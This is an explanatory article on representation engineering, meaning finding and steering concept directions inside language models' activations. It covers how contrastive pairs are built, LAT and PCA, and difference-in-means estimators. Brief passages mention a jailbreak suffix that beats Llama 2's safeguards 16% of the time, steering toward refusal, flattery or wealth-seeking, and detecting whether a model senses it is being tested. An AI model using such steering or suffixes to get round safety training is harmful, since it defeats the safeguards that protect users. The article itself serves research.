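# Representation engineering and preference-based steering of large language models

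## What representation engineering is

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding high-level concepts, such as honesty or harmfulness, in a neural network's internal numbers and altering those numbers to change the network's behaviour. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the field in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), though most of its techniques are older.

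The usual procedure starts from pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as honesty. A researcher runs the model on an honest answer and a lie, records its internal numbers each time, and takes the difference. Researchers can use the resulting list of numbers to measure how much of the concept is present when the model processes new text. Adding the list to the model's internal numbers while it writes can push the output towards the concept. Preference-based steering applies this procedure to pairs of answers to the same prompt, one wanted and one unwanted. Some methods average the differences over the pairs, while others train the list to make the wanted answers more likely.

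Representation engineering mostly works on a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text. Prompting instead changes the input text, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Because representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, someone who can only type into a chat window cannot steer a model this way.

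### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main modules. The attention module moves information between tokens and consists of many parallel units called heads. The second module is a small network that processes each token separately.

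Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, give a convenient picture of how these parts fit together. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

next vector = current vector + output of the layer

This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers will process it as they would the output of an earlier layer.

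An activation, also called a hidden state or representation, is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input text. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers in the smallest version and 1,600 in the largest.

### Directions, scores and the linear idea

An activation is a vector, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A direction is another vector in that space, along which a concept is supposed to vary. If the concept is honesty, for example, activations from honest text should lie further along the direction than activations from lies. An activation's score is its dot product with the direction, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

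In a toy model with three numbers per activation, an activation might be (2, −1, 3) and the honesty direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The score is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. Adding twice the direction changes the activation to (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the score to 5.6. Adding α times a direction of length 1 always raises the score by exactly α. Only an experiment can show whether this also makes the model's answers more honest.

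The classic evidence that concepts correspond to directions comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took the word vectors of a neural network trained only to predict text and found that the same relation between words appeared as roughly the same difference between their vectors. "Apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". To test this, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogies of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?", computed the point where the answer should lie, and looked up the nearest word. With their best vectors, this method got 39.6% right, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

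The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, or small bundles of directions, in activation space. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all of them are, and finds much more support for the weak one. Some features, such as the state of a board during a game, appear to be non-linear. The weak form is enough to make representation engineering worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is linear. Even a concept that looks linear may need more than one direction. Li and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false answers, then found a second direction at right angles to it that also did better than chance.

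A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles, and moving the activations along one direction also changes their scores along others. Suppose the directions for honesty and formal style each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3. Adding 10 units along the honesty direction then also raises the formality score by 3. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore warn that intervening on one concept can disturb others and make the model less coherent overall, and that several interventions at once may strengthen or cancel each other.

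### The proposal of October 2023

Zou and colleagues proposed treating representations, rather than neurons or the connections between them, as the basic unit for studying a network. They divided the work into representation reading, which locates a concept in the activations and tracks it, and representation control, which changes the activations to change behaviour. They wanted to capture both concepts, such as truthfulness or the probability of an event, and functions, their term for processes a model carries out, such as lying or seeking power.

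Their standard procedure for reading, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), takes its name from medical scanning. *Representation Engineering*, a summary for general readers from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked, also compares the honesty experiment to brain scanning. The researchers ask the model to answer a question truthfully and then with a lie, and compare its internal states, much as a neuroscientist compares brain scans of a person doing different tasks. A brain scanner gives a blurred and indirect measurement, whereas a researcher with access to a language model can record every activation exactly, and the main difficulty is interpreting the activations.

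Results from the two tasks can also be checked against each other. A direction that separates honest text from lies might only track something that happens to accompany honesty, so Zou and colleagues treat reading alone as evidence of correlation. If adding the direction changes the model's answers in the expected way, that is causal evidence. They caution that a direction that works well for reading a concept may still work poorly for control.

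### Top-down against bottom-up

The proposal takes its framing from a dispute in cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains thought by identifying neurons and tracing the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains thought through spaces of representations that whole populations of neurons form, and leaves the connections between individual neurons to be worked out later. To study how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, a Sherringtonian would follow the signal from cells that respond to motion to cells that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian would record many cells at once and plot their joint activity as a point moving through a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the monkey's choice.

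The machine-learning counterpart of the Sherringtonian view is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network into circuits, small groups of connected parts with an identifiable job. Zou and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on it alone. Finding circuits takes a lot of manual work. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some image-recognition networks keep working after experimenters remove entire layers, and language models show similar properties. More generally, complex systems have emergent behaviour that none of their parts has, and changing one small mechanism can have diffuse effects elsewhere. Safety engineers therefore tend to work from the top down.

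In a later talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) illustrated the point about emergence with the ideal gas law. This short equation relates pressure, volume and temperature, and lets us predict the state of a gas without following individual particles. He hopes for similar general rules about neural networks.

Of these arguments, the practical one about labour is hard to dispute as a description of 2023. The one about removed layers is weaker, because it counts only against circuits in which every part is indispensable. A circuit with backup parts would still work without those layers. The comparison with the gas law helps both sides. Physicists can derive the law from the motion of particles, so they know roughly where it breaks down (at high pressure, for instance), but nobody has a comparable derivation for an honesty direction.

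The main objection to representation engineering is that it leaves the mechanism unexplained. A researcher can find a direction along which activations differ between honest and dishonest text without knowing which heads and layers produced the difference or what the later layers do with it. Successful steering shows that changing the activations works, but not why. Li and colleagues, who made a model more truthful this way, state that they make "no claims about mechanistically understanding" the effect on the model's representations. This is also a practical problem, because without the mechanism it is difficult to predict on which new inputs a direction will stop working.

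The Hopfieldian view has the same problem in neuroscience. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a workshop at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, stated that the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate the circuit mechanisms that give rise to representational spaces, and that it was unclear whether the two views could merge. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues call for research on both circuits and representations, though they insist that representations deserve study at their own level, as biology does alongside chemistry.

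### Where the methods came from

Word-vector arithmetic applies to single words, and it took another decade to steer a model that writes whole sentences. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2. They then adjusted the vector by gradient descent (many small corrections that each reduce the error) until the model reproduced one chosen sentence, while keeping the model's weights frozen. This worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but failed at the final output stage.

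They then found such vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to a sentence's own vector could flip its sentiment. With "the taste is excellent!", strengths of 0.5 and 1 had no effect. At 1.5 the model repeated itself about a "bitter taste", and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." This method already had many features of later steering, including the difference of averages and the loss of fluency at high strengths. It took a lot of computation because every sentence needed its own round of optimisation.

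Li and colleagues removed that step in June 2023. Their method, Inference-Time Intervention, used TruthfulQA, 817 questions likely to elicit common misconceptions, which they turned into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labeled true or false. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, while many did no better than chance. During generation, they shifted the outputs of only the heads with the most accurate probes in the truthful direction, by a set number of standard deviations. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

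They also measured a 40% gap between how accurately probes classified answers and how accurately a model answered questions, and took it as a sign that models represent true information that doesn't appear in their answers. The gap may overstate how much of it there is, because classifying an answer as true or false is easier than writing a true one, and random guessing gets half of the classifications right.

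Activation Addition followed in August, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The method needs only two prompts and no labels or training. In one example, the researchers ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In another test, adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer raised the share of the largest GPT-2 model's completions that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

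However, Rimsky and colleagues objected in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023) that steering with a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours or hold up when the prompts changed. Their version averages over many examples. If r is the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on counterexamples, and α is the steering strength, each activation v becomes v + αr. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this formula adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the steered model behaves.

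Adding a concept vector to a frozen language model was not a new idea by October 2023, and Turner and colleagues point out that their work came before that of Zou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues claim a broader contribution than steering. They treated reading and control as one programme, with a common set of experiments for testing whether a direction is merely correlated with a concept or has a causal role. LAT can extract a direction without labels for the concept. For control, they introduced contrast vectors, which they compute afresh for each input, and Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains small additional weights to have a similar effect permanently. They also studied a far wider range of topics, including honesty, emotion, social bias and memorised text. Their remark that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning is harder to accept, since they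 cite years of earlier research on concepts as directions.

### Similar names, and two meanings of "preference"

Four abbreviations in this literature are easy to mix up. RepE, or representation engineering, is the field. RePS, or Reference-free Preference Steering, is a training objective for steering with pairs of wanted and unwanted answers. ReFT, or representation fine-tuning, is a family of methods that train a small component to edit activations while the model's own weights stay frozen. LoRRA trains additional weights instead, so it is not a ReFT method.

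The word "preference" causes more serious confusion. Ordinarily, a preference is someone's judgement that one of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers collect these judgements to train chatbots, for example with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. In work on steering, "chosen" often marks only the behaviour that the vector should produce. A researcher who wants a flattery vector labels the flattering answer as chosen and the candid answer as rejected, without having to believe that flattery is better. Swapping the labels gives a vector for candour from the same data.

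A vector can be calculated in the same way from human judgements or behaviour labels, but the results support different claims. A vector from human judgements reflects whatever led people to pick those answers, which may include a confident tone or agreement with their own opinions. Li and colleagues have a similar worry about training on human approval, because some form of deception could turn out to be the best way to please an annotator. Their own method relies on labels for truth. A vector from behaviour labels contains no information about what people want. If it works, the researcher can control a behaviour, but this does not show whether the behaviour is desirable.

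## Writing the contrasting pairs and recording activations

Whatever the labels on a set of pairs mean, the direction computed from them reflects every consistent difference between the two sides, including differences the researcher never intended. A simplified formula shows the problem:

activation difference for one pair = concept + side effect + noise

The side effect is anything that regularly changes along with the concept, such as answer length. The noise is whatever differs from pair to pair without a pattern. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the noise roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so 400 pairs leave about a twentieth of the noise in a single pair, but averaging does not shrink the side effect. To remove the side effect, a researcher has to write different pairs or identify it and subtract it.

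### Templates for concepts and functions

To study a concept, Zou and colleagues usually place each text, which they call a stimulus, in a template that prompts the model to judge how much of the concept the text contains. Their template for utility (roughly, how good a situation is for the person in it) begins with "Consider the happiness in the following scenario", then gives the scenario, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is".

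For example, two situations from their collection on emotions are a street musician playing your favourite song perfectly and you finding a worm in your apple. The researcher puts each into the template, runs the model once on each, and records the activation at the final "is", so the model never has to finish the sentence. Subtracting the worm activation from the musician activation gives one difference.

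The order of the template matters because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. By the final "is", the model has processed both the scenario and the question about happiness, whereas nothing has prompted it to assess happiness by the end of a bare scenario. Zou and colleagues tested this on the utility task of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, with the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Without the template, their method became much less accurate at picking the better of two scenarios.

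Functions need a different set-up, because the aim is to catch the model carrying out a process. For honesty, the experimental prompt is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the reference prompt replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest". The researcher then supplies the reply too, say "Paris is in France", and uses the same reply under both prompts. Because honesty should affect every word of a reply, Zou and colleagues cut the reply after each token and compare the activations there. Writing h for the activation at the last token:

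difference at token k = h(honest prompt, first k tokens of reply) − h(dishonest prompt, first k tokens of reply)

If each word is one token, "Paris is in France" yields four differences.

Both sides of each pair contain the same true statement, so its truth cannot explain the difference in activations. The difference could come from the prompt, even from the mere presence of the word "dishonest". A direction computed from these pairs may therefore track the role that the prompt assigns. Finding out whether it also tracks uninstructed lying requires tests on text without such a prompt.

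Some topics allow both templates. For morality, researchers can use the concept template to ask the model how acceptable an action is, or the function template to tell it to pretend to be a highly moral or highly immoral person. Zou and colleagues found that the function template worked better for tracking the model's own inclination to act immorally. The pairs have to match what is under study, whether that is the model recognising that a described act is wrong or being about to do something wrong itself.

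### Opposed instructions

The honesty prompts differ in a couple of words, but many published pairs of instructions are less closely matched. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a formality pair made up of an instruction to write a professional email about quarterly performance and an instruction to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two differ in formality, but also in recipient, genre and probably length. A vector that makes answers look more like business emails will raise a formality score even if it doesn't capture formality in general. The truthfulness pair in the same list has a similar problem, because summarising an event accurately and making up details about it are different tasks. Asking for a formal and a casual version of the same email to the same recipient would give a cleaner contrast.

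At the other extreme, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Only the last word differs, so in a model that processes text from left to right, all earlier activations are identical and the whole difference arises at that word. Differences in topic, genre and sentence structure therefore can't affect the direction. However, the direction may capture the words "happy" and "sad" themselves and do poorly on a story that conveys a mood without naming it.

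### Multiple-choice questions

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* uses pairs that differ in a single token to represent behaviours. In one example, the model is told of a plan to make it use more slang and asked whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researchers append "(A" to one copy of the question and "(B" to the other, and record the activation at the letter. Because the question and both options are the same in each copy, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the effects of topic, wording and length. The remaining difference reflects both the choice of option and the letter itself.

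The letter is easy to deal with in principle. Let b be the difference due to the behaviour and ℓ the difference between an "A" and a "B". When A is the wanted answer, the pair gives b + ℓ, and when B is the wanted answer it gives b − ℓ. If A is right in a share p of the questions, the average is

b + (2p − 1)ℓ

The letter component cancels when p = 0.5, but when p = 0.7 the vector still contains 0.4ℓ, and part of its apparent effect will come from making the model more likely to answer A.

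The researchers also check for this problem by plotting the activations in two dimensions and looking at how they cluster. The activations always separate by answer letter, regardless of the data's quality. If the pairs capture the behaviour, the activations should also separate by whether the answer matches it. In their Llama 2 models, this second separation appeared about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the smaller model it appeared abruptly at layer 10.

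Balancing the letters does not completely remove their effect. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that models were easier to steer towards the wanted answer when it had a particular letter, and that this letter depended on the dataset. It was B for one set of questions about accepting correction and A for one about self-awareness. In datasets where the answers are always "Yes" or "No", the choice of word had a similar effect. The formula above assumes that b is the same size whichever letter goes with it, and these results suggest that it often isn't.

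A deeper objection is that appending "(A" may not put the model in the state it would be in if it had chosen A. The Llama 2 researchers checked this by letting the model continue after the letter. When a Sikh user asked whether it agreed with the user's religious views, the model agreed after one letter and mentioned other spiritual paths after the other. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found cases where the continuation did not match the letter. In one, they asked whether to keep a secret hoard of gold and appended the letter for keeping it. Even with a wealth-seeking vector added, the model wrote that it could not recommend keeping the gold. For requests that the model normally refuses, the continuation contradicted the appended choice in nearly all of their training examples.

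If the model's continuation is unaffected by the letter, the activation at the letter is unlikely to represent the behaviour well. The failures are worst for behaviours that safety training suppresses, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to study. Checking for this only requires generating a few continuations before computing anything else.

### Whole answers

Cao and colleagues instead use a question without answer options and two complete answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. Human preference datasets have the same form. These answers are much closer to what a steered model will have to write, but they differ from each other in many ways at once. A refusal may be two sentences long and open with an apology while the compliant answer runs to several paragraphs, so length, tone and vocabulary change along with willingness to help.

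*AmbiSteer* (2026), which tries to make vision-language models acknowledge ambiguous questions, describes this as a trade-off. Multiple-choice pairs give a more controlled contrast, but their vector then has to work in a different format, open-ended writing. The study builds both kinds because it is unclear in advance which matters more.

Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that neither format is enough by itself. They made one vector by averaging activations over multiple-choice pairs and another by averaging over free-form pairs, and neither got Llama 2 to answer any harmful request. They also tested requests with an added string of text designed to break the model's safeguards, which succeeded 16% of the time without steering. Subtracting the multiple-choice vector did not change that rate, while subtracting the free-form vector cut it to 3%. This favours free-form pairs for defence,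 but the two methods also chose their layers differently, which may have contributed to the difference.

Another kind of pair matches an ordinary answer with one that contains a chosen concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use concepts as varied as terms related to apple trees and the inclusion of a telephone number. They started from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. Its training data has 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, but the two halves answer different instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore generated ordinary answers to the 72 instructions whose answers contained the concept, which gave them 72 matched pairs per concept for their training objective, RePS.

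Both answers now respond to the same instruction, so its topic no longer separates them, but other differences remain. An answer about sorting a list that also has to mention apple trees may be longer and will probably be less coherent, and a vector could capture that incoherence as well as the concept. The ordinary answer lacks the concept rather than opposing it, so the pair contains no example of avoiding apple trees on purpose. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers containing the concept, so some of the difference may come from its style.

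### Confounds across the whole dataset

A dataset can contain too many examples from one topic even when each contrasting pair looks reasonable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of this on ten AxBench concepts. The researchers sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed vectors with several methods, including one that centres the activations on an overall average. With that method, the steering score fell from 0.565 on the natural mix to 0.306 on the skewed data. The resulting vector mostly represented the dominant topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to that topic's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

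When the researchers used the topic labels to remove that direction, the score on the skewed data was 0.583. Their own method, which estimates the irrelevant variation from the concept labels alone, reached 0.543. The experiment covers only ten concepts and a severe skew, but it isolates the cause well because the datasets were the same size and removing one direction restored the score.

Confounds can also come from how a model fails. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). On the contradiction items, the model almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed. A researcher who contrasts successes with failures to find a direction for good reasoning therefore mostly gets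 the difference between two label words. Because the problem is in the pairs, extracting the direction by principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation, did not help and lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

The study describes three remedies. A researcher can balance successes and failures within each class, so that the labels cancel as the letters A and B do. They can remove the vector's component along the model's output directions for words. Or they can swap the labels in the template, so that the same logical relation goes with the opposite word. The second remedy needs no new data, but it removes a label preference only if the preference shows up in those output directions at the layer in question.

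The model's existing preferences between the answers also affect the vector. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built vectors by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, with 80 question pairs per condition. In one condition the model already gave more probability to the correct answers, and in the other to the wrong ones. The two vectors pointed in opposite directions in the study's projection, even though the labels meant the same thing in both conditions. So a "correctness" vector may partly represent which answer the model already favoured. A researcher can test for this by recording which answer the unsteered model favours in each pair, then computing one vector from the pairs where it favours the correct answer and another from the pairs where it favours the wrong one.

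### How many pairs, and how good

Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 pairs. They often pair unlabelled texts at random, since two random scenarios will usually differ somewhat in happiness, and they see not needing human annotators as an advantage. Pairs with a larger contrast can still be better. For power, they found a direction that generalised further when they ranked the scenarios and paired those with very different amounts of power.

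Small sets can work well. On TruthfulQA, five examples that a Llama 2 model had generated itself gave an average accuracy of 60.6% across three model sizes, compared with 56.8% for fifty examples from a school science test. However, Zou and colleagues report that on other question-answering tasks, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the few sampled texts shared some superficial feature. An average over several random samples can hide these bad runs, but someone who builds a single vector from a single sample may get one of them.

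The Llama 2 researchers used far more pairs, from 290 for accepting correction to 1,000 for flattery and for made-up facts. Computing a vector still took only about five minutes on a single graphics processor, because each text needs just one run through the model.

When many pairs are written by machine, they need to be filtered. For a pair of words such as "bank" and "treasury", *AutoLexSteer* (2026) generates 500 pairs of lists of associated words. It discards lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, lists with vague fillers such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. It also tests whether the lists can be distinguished by the model's activations, and merges near-duplicates that would inflate the sample size. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain. The length rule is worth copying in other settings, because length differences are easy to overlook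 but can be measured with little effort.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that a vector averaged from pairs can be no better than the data, and that steering is limited by how well the positive and negative activations separate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap between positive and negative activations and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour, which suggests that the gap is a poor measure of the pairs' quality. The two findings are compatible because the groups can be far apart due to length or genre, and can overlap a lot despite a large gap if the activations within each group are widely scattered.

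### Which token to record

The researcher also has to decide which token's activation to keep. For concepts, Zou and colleagues use the last token of the template by default, but the concept word itself also works if it comes after the text. In the utility template, this is the second "happiness", because the first comes before the scenario and its activation cannot contain information about the scenario. If the word is split into several tokens, such as "truth", "ful" and "ness", they suggest using the most representative one or an average. On the utility task, both choices gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token also did in the later layers.

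The two positions respond differently to pressure from the user. Zou and colleagues computed directions from neutral prompts, then tested them on prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer and added that they were curious what the model thought. The accuracies on the utility task, in per cent, were:

| Llama 2 chat model | Last token, neutral prompt | Last token, misleading prompt | "Happiness", neutral prompt | "Happiness", misleading prompt |
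|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 79.2 | 67.8 | 76.5 | 74.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | 80.4 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| 70 billion parameters | 79.4 | 73.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 |

With the smallest model, reading activations at the last token lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while reading them at the concept word lost only 1.9. The accuracy of the model's stated judgements fell even more, from 80.3% to 57.7%. A plausible explanation is that the model prepares its reply at the last token, so the activation there mixes its assessment of the scenario with the influence of the user's suggestion, whereas the concept word comes several tokens before the reply.

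The advantage does not hold everywhere. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token but barely changed at "ful", from 52.4% to 51.8%. With the largest model, however, accuracy fell about 6 points at the last token and about 12 at "ness". It also fell about 6 points at "truth", though from a higher starting point. Moving to the concept word is therefore worth trying, but which piece of the word to use has to be tested for each model and task.

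For functions, Zou and colleagues record activations at every token of the answer, because they reason that a model must keep applying the function as it produces each one. Multiple-choice pairs leave less choice about where to record, because the two copies are identical until the answer letter.

Whatever the choice, the code has to find the right token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates test prompts from real use, found that a fixed position often landed on the end-of-text marker or on padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The researchers instead located the closing parenthesis after the answer letter, separately for each model architecture. This kind of error is easy to miss because the code still runs and the subtraction returns a vector of the right size.

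## Computing a direction from the pairs

After recording the activations, a researcher reduces the many pairs of vectors to a single direction. The obvious way is to subtract within each pair and average the differences. The standard reading procedure, LAT, uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead. The two methods can give perpendicular directions from the same pairs.

### How LAT computes a reading vector

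For each pair, Zou and colleagues subtract one activation from the other and normalise the difference. They give no formula for the normalisation, but if it means scaling every difference to length 1, it stops a few pairs with very large differences from dominating the result. They then run PCA on the differences and use the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the reading vector for that layer.

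PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction, because if v is a solution, so is −v. To find which end means "honest", Zou and colleagues score the training texts, compare the scores with binary labels, and flip the vector if the texts labeled honest tend to score lower. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering, compares the average score of the positive examples with that of the negative ones. The gap between those averages equals the dot product of the vector with the difference in means, so the difference in means determines the sign even when the direction comes from PCA. If the gap is close to zero, the component probably tracks something other than the concept.

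Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised because PCA never uses labels, but they did use labels to choose the sign and the layer. For TruthfulQA, they used 25 labelled questions from a school science test in one set-up and five extra model-generated examples in another. The choice of layer can matter a lot. With six example questions and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy averaged 54.2% when they chose the layer using those six questions, and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test itself. Only the lower figure is a fair estimate of the method's accuracy on new questions.

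Choosing a sign and one of a few dozen layers takes much less labelled data than training thousands of weights, so "lightly supervised" would be a better description. For functions such as honesty, the researcher also knows which activation came from the honest prompt and which from the dishonest one, so every activation is in effect labelled without manual annotation.

### Why LAT alternates the signs

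Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average from every vector. If the researcher always subtracts the dishonest activation from the honest one, every difference contains the shift from dishonest to honest. The average contains this shift too, so centring removes it, and PCA finds only what varies from pair to pair. Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair has exactly the same difference. Centring then leaves only zero vectors, so the first principal component is undefined.

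For functions, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second difference before running PCA:

input i = (−1)^i × (honest activation i − dishonest activation i)

The reversed and unreversed differences roughly cancel in the average, so centring removes very little. The concept then appears as variation, with half of the inputs at each end of the line. For concepts, the random pairing already mixes the signs. Im and Li leave the reversal out of their formula for PCA, so their extreme case is not an objection to LAT as Zou and colleagues define it. If every difference is v, the alternated inputs are −v, v, −v, v, and PCA recovers v.

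*EasySteer* includes two versions of PCA that handle the shift shared by the pairs differently. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, leaving half the difference and its negative, which has the same effect as alternating the signs. "Diff PCA" uses the differences unchanged, so it loses the shared shift if the PCA routine centres its input.

### An example in two dimensions

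Suppose that each activation has two numbers. The first represents the concept and the second a confound, such as the length of the text. Four pairs give these differences:

(1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, −3)

In every pair, the wanted text has one more unit of the concept. It is three units longer in two pairs and three units shorter in the other two, so the average difference is (1, 0), which is the concept's direction.

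For LAT, reversing the first and third differences gives (−1, −3), (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3). Their average is (0, 0). The first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the confound. Its dot product with the average difference is zero, so the labels don't determine its sign either.

If the confound is 0.5 instead of 3, its variance falls to 0.25 and PCA finds the concept. Without the reversals, the first number is 1 in every difference and has no variance, so PCA returns the confound even when it is small.

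| Method | Confound of ±3 | Confound of ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| PCA with alternated signs | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| PCA without alternated signs | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

A general formula lies behind the table. When the alternated inputs average to zero, their variance along a direction of length 1 is

(average difference along it)² + variance of the original differences along it

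PCA picks the direction along which the pair differences have the largest total squared projection. This direction captures the concept when the shift shared by the pairs is large compared with everything else that varies between them, so closely matched pairs matter more for LAT than for averaging.

The difference in means did well here only because the confound cancelled. With three pairs at +3 and one at −3, the average would be (1, 1.5), and with all four at +3, both methods would return the direction of (1, 3). The average also doesn't show how much the pairs vary. In this example it is (1, 0), even though each pair differed three times as much in length as in the concept. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a neural network for particle physics, notes more generally that large effects in single pairs can cancel in the difference in means.

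### Other estimators, and a comparison on utility

In a study of utility, Zou and colleagues compared PCA with four other ways to compute a direction:

- The difference in means, here for high-utility against low-utility scenarios, equals the average of the pair differences when every text belongs to a pair.
- K-means sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each activation to the nearer cluster average and recomputing the averages. The direction is one cluster average minus the other.
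- Logistic regression trains one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The list of weights is the direction.
- Prompt difference subtracts "Hate" from "Love", much as Activation Addition does, and needs no dataset.

Researchers can also learn a vector by gradient descent on the model's outputs, which takes more computation than any of these.

The researchers compared the directions in three tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They first measured how well each direction classified new scenarios. Then they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation. Finally, they removed each direction from the activations and measured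 how much accuracy fell, to see whether the model's judgements depended on it.

Logistic regression had the highest accuracy in the first test but caused little or no change in what the model wrote. The prompt difference did well at classifying and steering, but removing it did not noticeably change accuracy. PCA and K-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall.

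This evidence covers one concept in one model, and positive sentiment is only a rough stand-in for high utility, since a cheerful sentence can describe a bad situation. The logistic regression result still supports the warning that a good reading direction may steer poorly. Researchers have since found directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added.

### Why the best classifier may steer badly

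For example, suppose a concept raises the first number in an activation by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Both numbers also contain noise with a variance of 1, and the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.9. When the second number is unusually high, the noise in the first is probably high too. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first therefore reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.44 and keeps the gap between the two groups at 1, so the best direction for classification is (1, −0.9).

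Adding (1, −0.9) to an activation lowers the second number, although the concept has no effect on that number. The second number helps a classifier interpret the first, but changing it may disturb whatever it normally represents. The direction (1, −0.9) is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the averages while keeping the spread within each group small. Logistic regression would arrive at the same direction here, given enough data. If the noise were equally large in every direction, the discriminant and the difference in means would point the same way.

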